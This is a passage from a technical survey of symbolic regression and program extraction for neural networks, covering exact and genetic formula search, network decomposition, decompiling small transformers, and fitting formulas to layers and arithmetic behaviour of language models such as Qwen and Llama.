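Each combination of position and symbol has an unknown y, which is 1 if the symbol occupies that position and 0 otherwise. The formula x × (x + 1) has × at position 1, x at 2, + at 3, x at 6 and the constant 1 at 7, with positions 4 and 5 empty. Other unknowns represent the constants and the value v at each position in each row of data. In the row where x = 2, the value is 2 at position 2, 3 at position 3, and their product, 6, at position 1.

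Constraints keep the values consistent with the symbols. For an addition at position 3, they are

−M(1 − y) ≤ v₃ − (v₆ + v₇) ≤ M(1 − y),

where M is a large number. If y = 1, both ends are zero and v₃ has to equal the sum. If y = 0, the limits are so wide that they have no effect. Other constraints exclude malformed trees and many duplicates.

The solver then uses *branch and bound*. It first solves an easier problem in which y can be a fraction and convex conditions replace the nonlinear equations. A position can then hold, for example, half an addition and half a multiplication. The easier problem still allows every real formula, so no real formula can have a loss below the easier problem's minimum. The solver next splits the problem into cases, such as "× at position 1" and "anything else at position 1", and computes a lower bound on the loss for each. If it already has a formula with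 a loss of 2 and the bound for one case is 3, it can drop that case without evaluating any of its formulas. Once no cases are left, the best formula found so far is optimal.

As *Symbolic Regression using Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Optimization* (2020) points out, this guarantee also covers the constants, up to a numerical tolerance. Enumeration with a local optimizer cannot guarantee that. The search can also minimize the formula's size instead of its error. *Globally Optimal Symbolic Regression* (2017) looks for the simplest formula whose error stays below a chosen limit. This is close to finding a shortest description, but only for the recorded rows.

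The drawback of this method is its running time. Kim and colleagues tested it on 71 physics formulas, using ten rows of data, the seven-position tree above and a limit of three hours per problem. Based on the fastest of four versions for each problem, the solver finished 70% of the problems within ten minutes and failed to finish two. With the 2018 formulation, it failed to finish four. Finishing means proving which formula fits best among those that the small tree can hold, but 42 of the 71 original formulas need a deeper tree. Unlimited queries do not speed up the search, because each additional row adds a value and several constraints at every position.

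Sahinidis's group also uses the easier, fractional problem as a heuristic. *MINLP for regularized symbolic regression*, a set of slides by Fardis, Tumbalam Gooty and Sahinidis from a 2025 meeting, describes an algorithm that uses the fractions as probabilities to draw random trees, then fits the trees' constants. The slides report better predictions than those of PySR and two other genetic programs, but no proof of optimality. For a chemical process with two inputs, training the symbolic models took 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as training the other kinds of model compared.

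A newer variant checks candidates beyond the recorded data. Mitrai and Tang (2026), in *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery*, search for formulas that prove a system stable. A Lyapunov function is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every path the system can take. For the system dx/dt = −x, the function x² qualifies, because its rate of change is −2x². The solver imposes these conditions only at the recorded points, and a separate test checks each candidate from branch and bound over the whole domain. The search stops at the first candidate that passes, so the formula is valid everywhere but may not be the simplest one. The same design could search for a formula that equals a network component by testing for equality instead, although that test may be much harder.

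### Smallest circuits for Boolean functions

When inputs and outputs are bits, an exact search can return the smallest circuit that is correct on every input. The usual method uses a propositional logic solver, called a SAT solver. For a chosen number of gates r, one writes a logical formula that can be true only if some circuit with r gates computes the whole truth table. The formula's variables specify which two signals each gate reads, which function it applies to them, and what it outputs in each row.

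The search starts at r = 1 gate and raises r until the solver finds a solution, which describes a circuit. The solver's failure at r − 1 proves that no smaller circuit exists. For example, adding three bits to get a two-bit total takes five gates, and a solver can show that four are not enough. There are no numerical constants to fit, so the guarantee does not depend on an optimizer.

This search can also reach only small circuits. Alexander Kulikov and colleagues wrote in 2021 that computers find a circuit with seven gates almost instantly but may take more than a week to find one with thirteen. The size of the table also limits the search, because the logical formula needs a variable for each gate's output in every row. With 20 inputs and 13 gates, that is over 13 million variables for the gates' outputs alone.

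The solver can start with a few rows, which avoids writing out the whole table. Once it finds a circuit that fits those rows, a second search looks for an input on which the circuit and the target differ. Any such input becomes a new row, like a counterexample in L*, and the solver runs again. If no such input exists, the circuit is correct. It is also minimal, because no smaller circuit fits even the selected rows. The target can then be a network instead of a table, but multiplying two 32-bit numbers already takes thousands of gates, so the method only works for very small components or networks that compute with a few bits.

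### Genetic search with PySR

Most people who need larger formulas use genetic programming. PySR, a popular open-source genetic programming tool written by Miles Cranmer, keeps several populations of formulas and evolves them separately. At each step it draws a small random sample from one population and usually selects the formula with the best combination of low loss and small size. It then makes a copy with a random change, such as a different operation, an extra branch or a slightly different constant. Sometimes it swaps branches between two formulas instead. New formulas replace the oldest ones in the population. At intervals it also simplifies formulas, tunes their constants with a numerical optimizer and moves good formulas to other populations.

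PySR records the best formula it has found at each size. The user can choose the most accurate formula or the one with the highest score, which Bartlett and colleagues describe as the steepest fall in the logarithm of the loss per added node. Noise-free outputs make this choice easier because the loss of the correct formula drops to the level of rounding error.

PySR can search for formulas with far more than ten nodes and many variables, but it can't guarantee that the formula it returns is the best. Desmond stresses that the probability of missing a good formula is unknown and depends on settings that nobody knows how to choose in advance. A failed run therefore does not show that a component has no short formula.

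A heuristic search can miss even a simple formula. Bartlett and colleagues tested exhaustive search and PySR on 100,000 noise-free points from the bell curve of the standard normal distribution. Exhaustive search found θ₁ × θ₀^(x²), which has seven nodes, with constants that matched 1/√(2π) and 1/√e to about eight decimal places. PySR, using the same primitives, found only approximations after five hours on 24 cores, and another five hours did not improve them. The full ten-hour run used slightly more computing time than Desmond's estimate for a complete ten-node enumeration. In Desmond's later comparison, the genetic program Operon did find the bell curve, but with superfluous constants that brought the formula to 11 nodes. Desmond concludes that most symbolic regression programs fail even on very simple problems, but one curve is limited evidence for such a general claim. The test does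 show that a search can go for hours without improving and still not have found the exact formula.

### How often searches recover a known formula

Tests on more formulas show that performance declines sharply with formula depth. Kim and colleagues gave three methods ten slightly noisy data points for each of their 71 physics formulas. The first two were their mixed-integer solver and a heuristic version that repeatedly changes a few nodes of its current formula. The third was AI Feynman, which trains a neural network on the data and uses it to find symmetries and split the problem into smaller ones.

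| Depth of the tree | Formulas | Mixed-integer solver | Heuristic version | AI Feynman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| 4 or 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The growth in the number of trees would suggest this drop. With four binary operations and three variables, going from depth three to depth four raises the number of full trees from 107 million to 4.6 × 10¹⁶. The two formulas that AI Feynman recovered at greater depth both contain √(1 − v²/c²). Kim and colleagues attribute these successes to its trigonometric functions, which allow a shorter expression for the root because cos(arcsin x) = √(1 − x²). The choice of primitives can thus determine whether a formula is easy to find or out of reach. AI Feynman is also at a disadvantage because it has to train a network on the small, noisy samples, which someone who already has a network to query would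 not need to do.

The choice of inputs can matter as much as the choice of method. Ruan and colleagues tested eight methods on fractions such as (x + 1)³/(x² − x + 1), with x between −1 and 1. Their own method recovered the formulas in every run, while the others, including PySR, almost always failed. On that interval the fractions closely resemble polynomials, so a search can easily return a polynomial that fits almost as well. Sampling x from −10 to 10 made the problem easier. A researcher who can query a neural network can use the wider interval, as long as the formula is meant to hold there.

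Recovery rates also depend on what counts as success. Ruan and colleagues count a run as a success if the correct formula appears anywhere on the final list of best formulas, even if a user would have picked another one. Kammerer and colleagues accept any formula whose error is below 10⁻⁸ of the variance, which can include very good approximations. A run can therefore meet either criterion without establishing an exact description.

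All these benchmarks use targets that someone wrote down as a short formula. For a component of a trained network, nobody knows beforehand whether a short formula exists. If a heuristic search finds nothing, the formula may be too long, the primitive set may lack the right operation, or the search may have missed a formula that exists. Exhaustive search can establish whether there is a formula of up to about ten nodes in one variable. Going much further requires breaking the component into pieces with few inputs each.

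## Splitting a network into parts small enough to solve

With the four arithmetic operations and three leaf symbols, there are 3.1 × 10¹⁵ trees with ten operations, too many to try. Suppose that five of the ten operations compute an intermediate value g, that the other five combine g with the original inputs, and that the value of g is known for every row of data. A search can then fit g first, among 31 million candidates, and then the rest, among 176 million. The second number is larger because g is now a fourth leaf symbol. A single search would test about 15 million times as many formulas as these two searches together.

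An ordinary data table has no column for g, but if a network computes g on the way to its output, anyone who can run the network can record g's values.

### N² candidates or 2N

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) give the general argument in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*. If functions f and g each have N candidates, a search for their composition must consider N² pairs. Fitting each function separately to its own recorded inputs and outputs requires considering only 2N candidates.

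In their example, a number z depends on 100 time steps with five measurements each:

z = (Σⱼ [exp(xⱼ₃) + cos(2xⱼ₁)])²

Written as a tree, with squaring as a single operation, this formula has 800 nodes and uses 200 of the 500 input variables. But it has the form f(Σⱼ g(xⱼ)), where g has seven nodes and five possible inputs, and f only squares its input. If each function requires a search through a billion candidates, searching for both together means checking 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching for them separately means checking 2 × 10⁹ candidates. At a billion formulas per second, the joint search would take 32 years and the separate searches would take two seconds in total.

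This count leaves out much of the reduction in the search, because even the joint search over 10¹⁸ candidates assumes that the formula has the form f(Σⱼ g(xⱼ)), with the same g at every step. Someone has to know or guess that form and build it into the network. The network must also learn a simple g, which its training data do not guarantee.

### Splits that queries can find

Some functions come apart without any access to intermediate values. AI Feynman exploits this. If f(x₁, x₂) is a product g(x₁)·h(x₂), then for any constants c₁ and c₂,

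f(x₁, x₂) · f(c₁, c₂) = f(x₁, c₂) · f(c₁, x₂).

For x₁²(x₂ + 1), with both constants equal to 1, the point (3, 4) gives 45 × 2 on the left and 18 × 5 on the right, which both equal 90. If the test succeeds at many points, the program fixes x₂ and fits g, then fixes x₁ and fits h. If adding the same amount to x₁ and x₂ never changes the output, the function depends only on their difference, so the program can replace the two variables with one.

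Udrescu and Tegmark's *AI Feynman* illustrates the method with Newton's law of gravitation for two masses at arbitrary positions, which has nine variables. Matching physical units reduces these to six ratios. Two symmetries of the second kind leave four variables, and the product test then separates one of them from the other three. Both remaining functions are simple enough for polynomial fitting, one of them after the program takes its reciprocal. The program found all 100 equations in a test set from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while earlier public software found 71. On a harder set, it raised the success rate from 15% to 90%.

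The tests need outputs at points that a data table rarely contains, so the program trains a network on the table and uses the network's outputs instead. The network only approximates the data, so the product test must allow errors of up to ten times the network's validation error. When the network itself is the target, the tolerance can shrink to rounding error, but passing at many points still doesn't prove that the split holds everywhere.

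### Force laws from graph networks

Cranmer and colleagues tested their argument on simulated particles that attract or repel one another. They used a graph network, which has two learned parts. An edge model takes the properties of two particles and outputs a vector called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach each particle, and a node model uses the sum to predict that particle's acceleration. The design resembles Newtonian mechanics, where a particle's acceleration depends on the sum of the forces on it, but the network isn't given those forces.

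The messages can be expected to encode forces because the messages a particle receives are added together, as are the forces on it. To get the right answer for any number of neighbours, the node model must turn a sum of messages into the sum of the corresponding forces, which makes it linear in the messages. If a message has as many components as a force, and the node model is invertible, each message must be a linear transformation of the force. If a message has 100 components, the network can distribute the same information among them in many other ways.

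The experiments compared a standard network, whose messages had 100 components, with three networks designed to keep messages small. A bottleneck network had only two or three components, to match the dimension of the simulated space. The other two had 100 components and a penalty on either the size of the components (L1) or how far each departs from pure random noise (KL). *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) repeated the experiment in two dimensions with four force laws and two messages for each, and added a fifth variant that removes the least variable components during training. The middle column below gives the share of variance in the messages that the true forces explain, over eight simulations. The last column counts formulas of the right form, including some that lack one direction or contain a stray constant.

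| Network | Variance explained (Cranmer and colleagues) | Formulas recovered, out of 8 (Tan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 to 4% | 4 |
| Bottleneck | 95 to 100% | 8 |
| L1 penalty | 98 to 100% in six simulations, under 1% in two | 6 |
| KL penalty | 19 to 88% | 4 |
| Pruning | – | 8 |

In the repeat experiment, the standard network predicted accelerations about as accurately as the bottleneck network for all four forces. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that a network's parts are worth fitting one by one.

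Where the messages were compact, symbolic regression usually found the force law. Tan and colleagues report that regression on the raw data fails to recover the forces, while PySR needed about ten minutes to fit an edge model. For a spring in two dimensions, Cranmer and colleagues obtained

0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025,

where Δx and Δy are the particles' separations along each axis and r is their distance. The true force, measured along one fixed direction, has the form (aΔx + bΔy)(1 − 1/r). The fit has this form except that 1.36 and 1.37 should be equal and the last constant should be zero.

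These formulas describe the physics better than they describe the network. For one message in an inverse-square simulation, the formula that PySR selected had a loss of 0.0128, compared with 0.0888 for the best constant. An exact description of the network would have reduced the loss to rounding error. The remaining error is the difference between what the network computes and the law it approximates. That difference can be useful to a physicist. In an application to dark matter, Cranmer and colleagues withheld the densest fifth of the data from training. On those data, the extracted formula had an average error of 0.089, compared with 0.142 for the network, although the network had been more accurate on the training data. But the formula is also least reliable as a predictor of the network's output on the withheld data.

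The split is also partly arbitrary. The formulas that Tan and colleagues recovered for two of the forces lacked the mass of the receiving particle. The edge model can output a force, which the node model divides by that mass, or it can do the division itself and output an acceleration. Both arrangements give the same predictions, so the one a network uses can be identified only from the recorded messages.

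### From a recurrent network to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) presents MIPS, a method that extracts whole programs, including loops, from recurrent networks. In these networks, an update function f computes the new hidden state from the old one and the next number in a list, and an output function g computes the answer from the hidden state. If the hidden state, which is the intermediate value here, can be recorded and decoded, then finding f and finding g are two separate regression problems, however long the list is.

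MIPS begins by looking for the smallest network that does the task. It orders about 75 million combinations of layer sizes by simplicity, trains five networks for each combination it tries, and searches for the simplest one that lets a network reach 100% test accuracy.

The weights of that network usually look random, because the same computation can be written in many coordinate systems. Multiplying the hidden state by an invertible matrix leaves every output the same if the weights before and after it are adjusted to compensate. When the update is linear, MIPS uses this freedom to choose coordinates in which the components of the hidden state interact as little as possible. It then rounds any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number to that number. For a network trained to add up the last five numbers, extraction without these steps gives lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With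 them, the extracted program stores the last five numbers, shifts them by one place at each step and returns their sum.

The next step turns the network into a finite-state machine. MIPS records the hidden states for all training examples and looks for a pattern in their positions. In one dimension, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they stand for the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. In several dimensions, the points can form a slanted grid, and MIPS finds its axes with a generalization of Euclid's algorithm. If the points instead form 2ᵇ tight clusters, MIPS treats each cluster as a string of b bits and tries every way of assigning the strings to the clusters. There are 24 possible assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

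Both functions are now lookup tables of integers or bits. For bits, a formula always exists, and MIPS keeps the shortest of the few forms it constructs. For integers, it tries a linear formula and then AI Feynman's brute-force search. The formulas go into a Python template that supplies the loop. For the addition of two binary numbers, starting from the last digits, the result is

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
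next_b = b+c+d > 1
```

where c and d are the next two digits, b is the carry, a is the digit of the answer, and ^ is exclusive-or. For 3 + 1, the digits 1 and 1 give 0 and carry 1, the digits 1 and 0 with the carry give 0 and carry 1, and the last carry gives 1. Read from the last digit backwards, the answer is 100, or four. This is the method taught in schools. Michaud and colleagues also proved, with the verification tool Dafny, that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof concerns the program, and it leaves open what the network does with numbers longer than those it was tested on.

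MIPS produced a program with 100% accuracy for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 from examples alone, but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The 62 tasks are a favourable sample, because Michaud and colleagues dropped any task that their networks had not learned perfectly. More than half of the 32 tasks MIPS solved are linear, such as summing recent numbers or recalling the number three steps back.

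MIPS can fail to extract a formula from a network that does its task perfectly, because it depends on decoding the hidden state correctly. It extracted addition in base 2 but in none of the bases from 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes. In some networks the hidden states nearly form a grid, but noise or curvature puts a few wrong integers into the lookup table. A person can still guess the rule from the table, but a search for a formula that fits every entry finds nothing. Other networks are not finite-state machines. Those trained to report the most frequent number in a list store continuous quantities, and rounding these to integers destroys the information.

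### A transformer built to be taken apart

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents the Discrete Transformer, which can handle continuous quantities. In an ordinary transformer, different pieces of information overlap in the residual stream, and an extraction method has to separate them. The Discrete Transformer prevents most of this overlap. It keeps the stream as a list of separate numbers and adds each new output to the end.

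An attention head copies one number from one position, and a small feed-forward unit reads two numbers from the list and outputs a third. At the start of training, each choice of what to read is a weighted mixture of the options, because gradients cannot improve an all-or-nothing choice. As a temperature setting falls from 10 to 0.1, each mixture gradually becomes a single selection.

To extract a formula, the method first checks whether each head nearly always reads from a fixed distance back, or nearly always picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each feed-forward unit, it records the inputs and outputs and runs PySR on them. Each unit has only two inputs, so there are few enough candidate formulas for PySR to find the right one reliably. The method then works backwards from the output, replacing each number with the formula that produced it and leaving out anything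 with a negligible weight.

To compute the parity of the last two bits, x and y, one head copies the previous bit and one unit computes 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61. The output layer multiplies this by −0.56 and adds 0.17x and 0.17y. With these rounded coefficients, the total is 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01. Rounding again to whole numbers gives x + y − 2xy, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The unit's formula is hard to interpret on its own, and the parity rule appears only once the parts are combined.

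With their outputs rounded to whole numbers, the extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks. They failed on binary addition (99%), which MIPS solves, and on balanced parentheses (98%), binary division by three (67%) and motion in a magnetic field (2%), which MIPS does not solve either. On five further tasks with continuous values, which MIPS cannot represent, typical errors ranged from less than a millionth to about 0.009. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules the usual arithmetic operators cannot express.

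They also used the architecture to steer which algorithm the network learns. For a simulated spring, the network normally learned yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ. When they hid the two most recent outputs, it learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁. Substituting the first rule into itself gives the second, so the two agree on all data that the spring can produce, and input-output examples could not have shown which one a network uses.

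The method produces a weaker network. Zhang and colleagues note that tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer, and their models are small. The method also doesn't help with networks already trained in the ordinary way.

### Programs from ordinary transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) does start from models trained in the ordinary way, though again small ones. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. One selects positions and averages their values, as an attention head does, and another applies a function at each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does.

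The first step is to translate the network into a form that has a separate variable for every path by which information can travel through it, for example "the token that head 2 of the first layer copied, as passed on by head 3 of the second". Each variable keeps the coordinates of its source, such as one entry per possible token, so every entry has a known meaning. The translation is exact if the network's normalization steps, which rescale each vector, can be replaced with linear ones. Networks can often be adjusted to allow this with little loss.

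The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network with four heads gives a 56-line program, and a four-layer network with four heads per layer gives one with 16,201,616 lines. The second step therefore removes whatever it can without changing the network's answers much, and replaces the remaining matrices with simple standard ones where possible. The method interleaves the two steps so that it never has to write out the full program. Both networks end up with equivalent three-line programs that average the characters seen so far and output the most frequent one.

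Another network learned which symbols may come next in a string of parentheses nested at most four deep. Its program uses the relative frequencies of opening and closing parentheses. It allows another opening parenthesis only if fewer than four are still open, and allows the string to end only when the counts are equal.

A shortened program is no longer guaranteed to match the network exactly. Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the network, at every relevant position, on at least 90% of random test inputs.

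The method's success depends on what the network learned. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, the networks still worked on the longer inputs, and the method found short programs for all eight. The networks also worked on longer inputs for 14 of the 17 formal languages, and the method succeeded for nine of those. It failed for the three tasks and three languages whose networks did not work on longer inputs.

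### One function in several parts

A network's parts can be harder to describe than the whole. Suppose one component outputs x² + sin 7x, another outputs x − sin 7x, and the next layer receives only their sum, x² + x. Fitting the sum directly is easier than finding two longer formulas for the components and then noticing that the sines cancel. Cancellations like this don't affect the training loss, which measures only the accuracy of the network's outputs.

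Tan and colleagues warn that a network without suitable constraints may spread one function over many components, each of which learns a fragment of it. The standard graph network, with its 100 message components, is an example. The argument for 2N candidates then fails, because N was the number of candidates for a short formula. If the fragments need formulas twice as long, splitting can make the search harder.

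A second obstacle is that a simple function can look complicated in the wrong coordinates. The function x³y has one term and passes the product test. In the coordinates u = x + y and v = x − y, the same function is

(u⁴ + 2u³v − 2uv³ − v⁴)/16.

It now has four terms, and the product test fails. There is little reason to expect a network to use x and y rather than u and v. Michaud and colleagues found that their recurrent networks usually stored integers along slanted axes with an offset, presumably because far more arrangements are slanted than straight.

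Tan and colleagues tested a network on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos described by three equations with at most three terms each. They randomly mixed the system's three variables into ten, then trained the network to compress the ten back into three and predict how those three change. The network found suitable coordinates, but only up to an arbitrary linear transformation. The formulas fitted to the network reproduce the system's two-lobed shape, but the first has nine terms when multiplied out, and the other two contain cubic terms. A linear change of coordinates cannot turn the quadratic Lorenz equations into cubic ones, so the cubic terms must be errors of the network or the fit.

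### The hardness of finding sparse coordinates

Finding the coordinates in which a function is simplest is NP-hard even for polynomials, as Baraskar, Dewan and colleagues (2024) prove in *NP-hardness of testing equivalence to sparse polynomials and to constant-support polynomials*. Given a polynomial f, written as a list of terms, and a number s, the problem is to decide whether f(Ax + b) has at most s terms for some invertible matrix A and vector b. The result holds over every field, including the rational and the real numbers.

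The proof translates 3-SAT formulas into polynomials, so that a satisfying assignment corresponds to a matrix that makes the polynomial sparse. The matrix needs only the entries −1, 0 and 1, and the whole polynomial is given without noise, so the difficulty doesn't come from finding precise real numbers or from missing information.

If f has s terms, it is NP-hard even to estimate the smallest possible number of terms to within a factor of s^(1/3 − ε), for any fixed ε > 0. For a polynomial with a million terms, that factor is somewhat below 100. The problem also stays NP-hard if the variables can be shifted but not mixed.

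Another of their theorems is even closer to the aim of splitting a network into parts with few inputs. It concerns finding coordinates in which every term contains at most five variables, with no limit on the number of terms. This is also NP-hard over the rationals and the reals, even if every term of the original polynomial has at most six variables.

Special cases can be much easier. A polynomial in ten variables whose terms are all quadratic can have 55 terms, but diagonalizing a matrix always gives coordinates in which it is a sum of at most ten squares. Baraskar and colleagues also point to an efficient algorithm for *random* sparse polynomials, in which each term is a product of randomly chosen variables. Given such a polynomial after an unknown change of coordinates, the algorithm usually recovers the sparse form from queries alone. So the theorem does not rule out methods that work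 on most polynomials of some natural kind. Whether the functions inside trained networks are of such a kind is an empirical question.

### Do trained networks avoid the worst case?

Udrescu and Tegmark are optimistic about symbolic regression because, they argue, the functions people care about are far from generic. They expected the problem to be NP-hard, two years before Virgolin and Pissis published their proof, and considered a generic function of many variables nearly impossible to discover. But in physics and many other sciences, they argue, functions tend to be smooth, have symmetries, separate into parts with no variables in common, and consist of a few elementary operations that each take one or two arguments. Each property lets a search replace one problem with smaller ones. They acknowledge that the reason these properties are so common is controversial and not fully understood.

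Their success rates support the claim for physics. But the test equations came from textbooks, and an equation gets into a textbook partly because people could find it and write it down. The tests therefore provide little evidence about functions for which nobody knows a formula, such as most of those that language models compute.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study a related problem, the search for small subnetworks that account for a network's behaviour. They prove many versions of it intractable in the worst case. General-purpose heuristics could still work well if trained networks have an internal structure "benevolent" to such searches, which they allow might be true. They think the evidence so far "speaks against this", because existing heuristics often disagree with one another, return subnetworks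 that fail to reproduce the behaviour, and perform very differently from task to task.

Neither paper responds to the other, and both could be right, because Udrescu and Tegmark write about the function to be learned, while Adolfi and colleagues write about the network that learns it. A simple function makes a simple network possible, but training may produce a different one. For example, the standard graph network learned simple, symmetric force laws, but its messages had almost no linear relation to the forces.

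The evidence that Adolfi and colleagues cite has a weakness, because a heuristic can miss structure that is there. PySR missed the bell curve, and MIPS missed rules that a person could still see in its lookup tables. It is just as hard to generalize from the successes, because Michaud and colleagues searched for the smallest network that could do each task, the Discrete Transformer has its structure imposed on it, and the graph networks worked best when their designers limited the messages.

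The transformers that Huang and colleagues decompiled are better evidence, because no one designed them to be readable. Models of similar size and design differed greatly in whether a short program could replace them, depending on the architecture, the random starting weights and when training stopped. This suggests that a particular network may or may not acquire benevolent structure. Huang and colleagues attribute their failures on networks that could not handle longer inputs to the networks themselves, which probably rely on rules of thumb with no short program. They concede that the method can also miss a short program that exists, for instance when the normalization steps cannot be made linear, as happened with one of the parenthesis languages. They think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied. It might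 still contain short subprograms for particular tasks, which they leave to future work.

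## Formulas fitted to the layers and behaviour of language models

Most of the networks that researchers have turned into short programs were small, and several had architectures designed to be readable. Tan and colleagues also tried symbolic distillation on two ordinary language models. They replaced whole feed-forward layers with formulas in one, and fitted formulas to the other's answers to arithmetic questions.

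### Eight formulas in place of a layer

The first model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, has 28 feed-forward layers. Each turns a vector of 1,536 numbers into another of the same length, using about 41 million weights. PySR cannot search effectively over that many variables, so Tan and colleagues shortened the vectors with principal component analysis. This method finds the directions along which the recorded vectors vary most and describes each vector only by its position along them. They kept 32 directions for a layer's input and eight for its output. PySR then searched for eight formulas in up to 32 variables, using 6,000 recorded examples and a primitive set with addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines and exponentials.

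Perplexity measured the damage. It is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A model that always split its probability equally among ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. The unmodified Qwen model had a perplexity of 10.79 on test text from Wikipedia.

Tan and colleagues distilled all 28 layers separately and ranked them by how much each replacement raised the perplexity on its own. They then added the replacements one by one, starting with the least harmful. For comparison, they removed the same layers. In a further control, they kept each layer with all its weights but reduced its input to the 32 directions and its output to the eight. The table gives the rise in perplexity.

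| Layers changed | Formulas | Reduction only | Layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

With one layer replaced, the model ran 2.4% faster and needed 158 megabytes less memory. With four, it ran 9.8% faster.

### Where the loss comes from

Replacing one layer with formulas raises perplexity by almost exactly as much as the reduction alone. When the layers are tested individually, the two increases differ by less than 0.1 in 24 of the 28. Tan and colleagues conclude that the loss comes mainly from reducing the dimensions and not from the formulas. In the second layer, however, the reduction raises perplexity by 4.8 and the formulas raise it by 1,982. One possible cause is a reciprocal whose denominator comes close to zero on inputs that were missing from the 6,000 examples.

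The equal losses do not show that short formulas can capture what a feed-forward layer does. The two losses would also be equal if the reduction destroyed nearly everything the layer contributes, because the formulas would then have little left to fit and could add little error. The last column suggests that something like this happened. The loss from removing the best layer is 0.565, and the formulas avoid only about a fifth of it.

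Even that fifth may not be due to the formulas. Principal component analysis subtracts the average vector first and adds it back at the end. If all eight formulas returned zero, the replacement would still output the layer's average, which the model lacks when the layer is removed. Tan and colleagues do not report a control that uses the average alone. With seven or more layers, the reduction on its own does more harm than removing the layers, so its performance is not an upper limit on how well a replacement can do. The order of the layers also slightly favours the formulas, because their results determined the ranking.

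The obstacle is therefore finding a few coordinates that preserve what the layer does, which has to happen before the search for formulas. The directions of greatest variance may not be the ones that matter for predicting the next token. Keeping more directions would preserve more of the layer's behaviour, but each one adds a variable to every formula or another formula to find, and 32 variables already allow an enormous number of candidate formulas. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in the Discrete Transformer by giving each unit only two inputs.

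The Qwen formulas are not exact in either sense. They come from a heuristic search, and eight formulas could have described the layer exactly only if all its outputs happened to lie in the eight chosen directions. The replacement is not really short either, because translating between the full vectors and the reduced ones takes 1,536 × (32 + 8) = 61,440 coefficients. That is several hundred times fewer than the layer's weights, which is why the model speeds up, but each variable in the formulas is still a weighted sum of 1,536 numbers of unknown meaning.

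The method has some merit as a way of saving computation. Tan and colleagues state that the versions with one to seven replaced layers offer the best available trade-off between speed and perplexity among models of similar size. Their measurements support this for up to four layers. With five replaced, the model processes 5,302 tokens per second at a perplexity of 14.21, while Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct processes 6,048 at the same perplexity.

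### Odd formulas for arithmetic

In their second experiment, Tan and colleagues treated all of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as a single function. They asked it to add or multiply two three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the 1s in a string of six binary digits. A short program extracted the final number from each reply, and PySR fitted a formula to the results.

PySR's list of best formulas contained the correct equation for every task except counting. However, PySR's scoring rule never selected it. For multiplication the rule chose

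x₁ · (x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin x₀)).

Tan and colleagues take this to mean that the model is mostly right but makes some systematic errors. The data must have contained some errors, because if every answer had been correct, x₀x₁ would have had zero loss and no other formula could have beaten it. This doesn't establish whether the errors follow the odd term.

For 484 × 726, the formula gives about 351,219 instead of 351,384, and for most other first factors the extra term is also small. But sin 132 is about 0.053, which makes the denominator almost zero. For 132 × 500, the formula misses the correct answer of 66,000 by more than 54,000, regardless of how the printed constants were rounded. The term describes the model if the model makes errors of that size with 132 but not with 131 or 133, and is otherwise an accident of the search. A few queries would settle this, as would repeating the search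 on new questions to see whether the same term comes back, but Tan and colleagues report neither test.

The search settings make an accident more likely. Tan and colleagues allowed only a single variable or constant inside a sine, so every wave in their formulas had a period of 2π, or about 6.28, while a wave that follows the last decimal digit needs a period of 10. A sine in the formula is still reasonable in principle, because language models do use periodic functions for arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by manipulating these helices.

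Other known errors would be just as hard to express as formulas. The research reviewed in *Close enough?* (2026) indicates that language models process numbers digit by digit, and that wrong answers to long additions are often off by one because noise pushes a carry across a digit boundary. None of PySR's available operations can pick out a digit. The odd terms are therefore more likely to be the search's best approximation to irregular mistakes than a description of how the model calculates.

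The counting task doesn't need regression, because six binary digits form only 64 strings, and 64 queries give a table that describes the model's answers to that prompt exactly. The chosen formula omits the last two digits. Tan and colleagues suggest a possible link to theorems that limit how well transformers can count, but those theorems concern strings of any length and don't explain a failure on strings of six digits.

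### Five laws of gravity from one network

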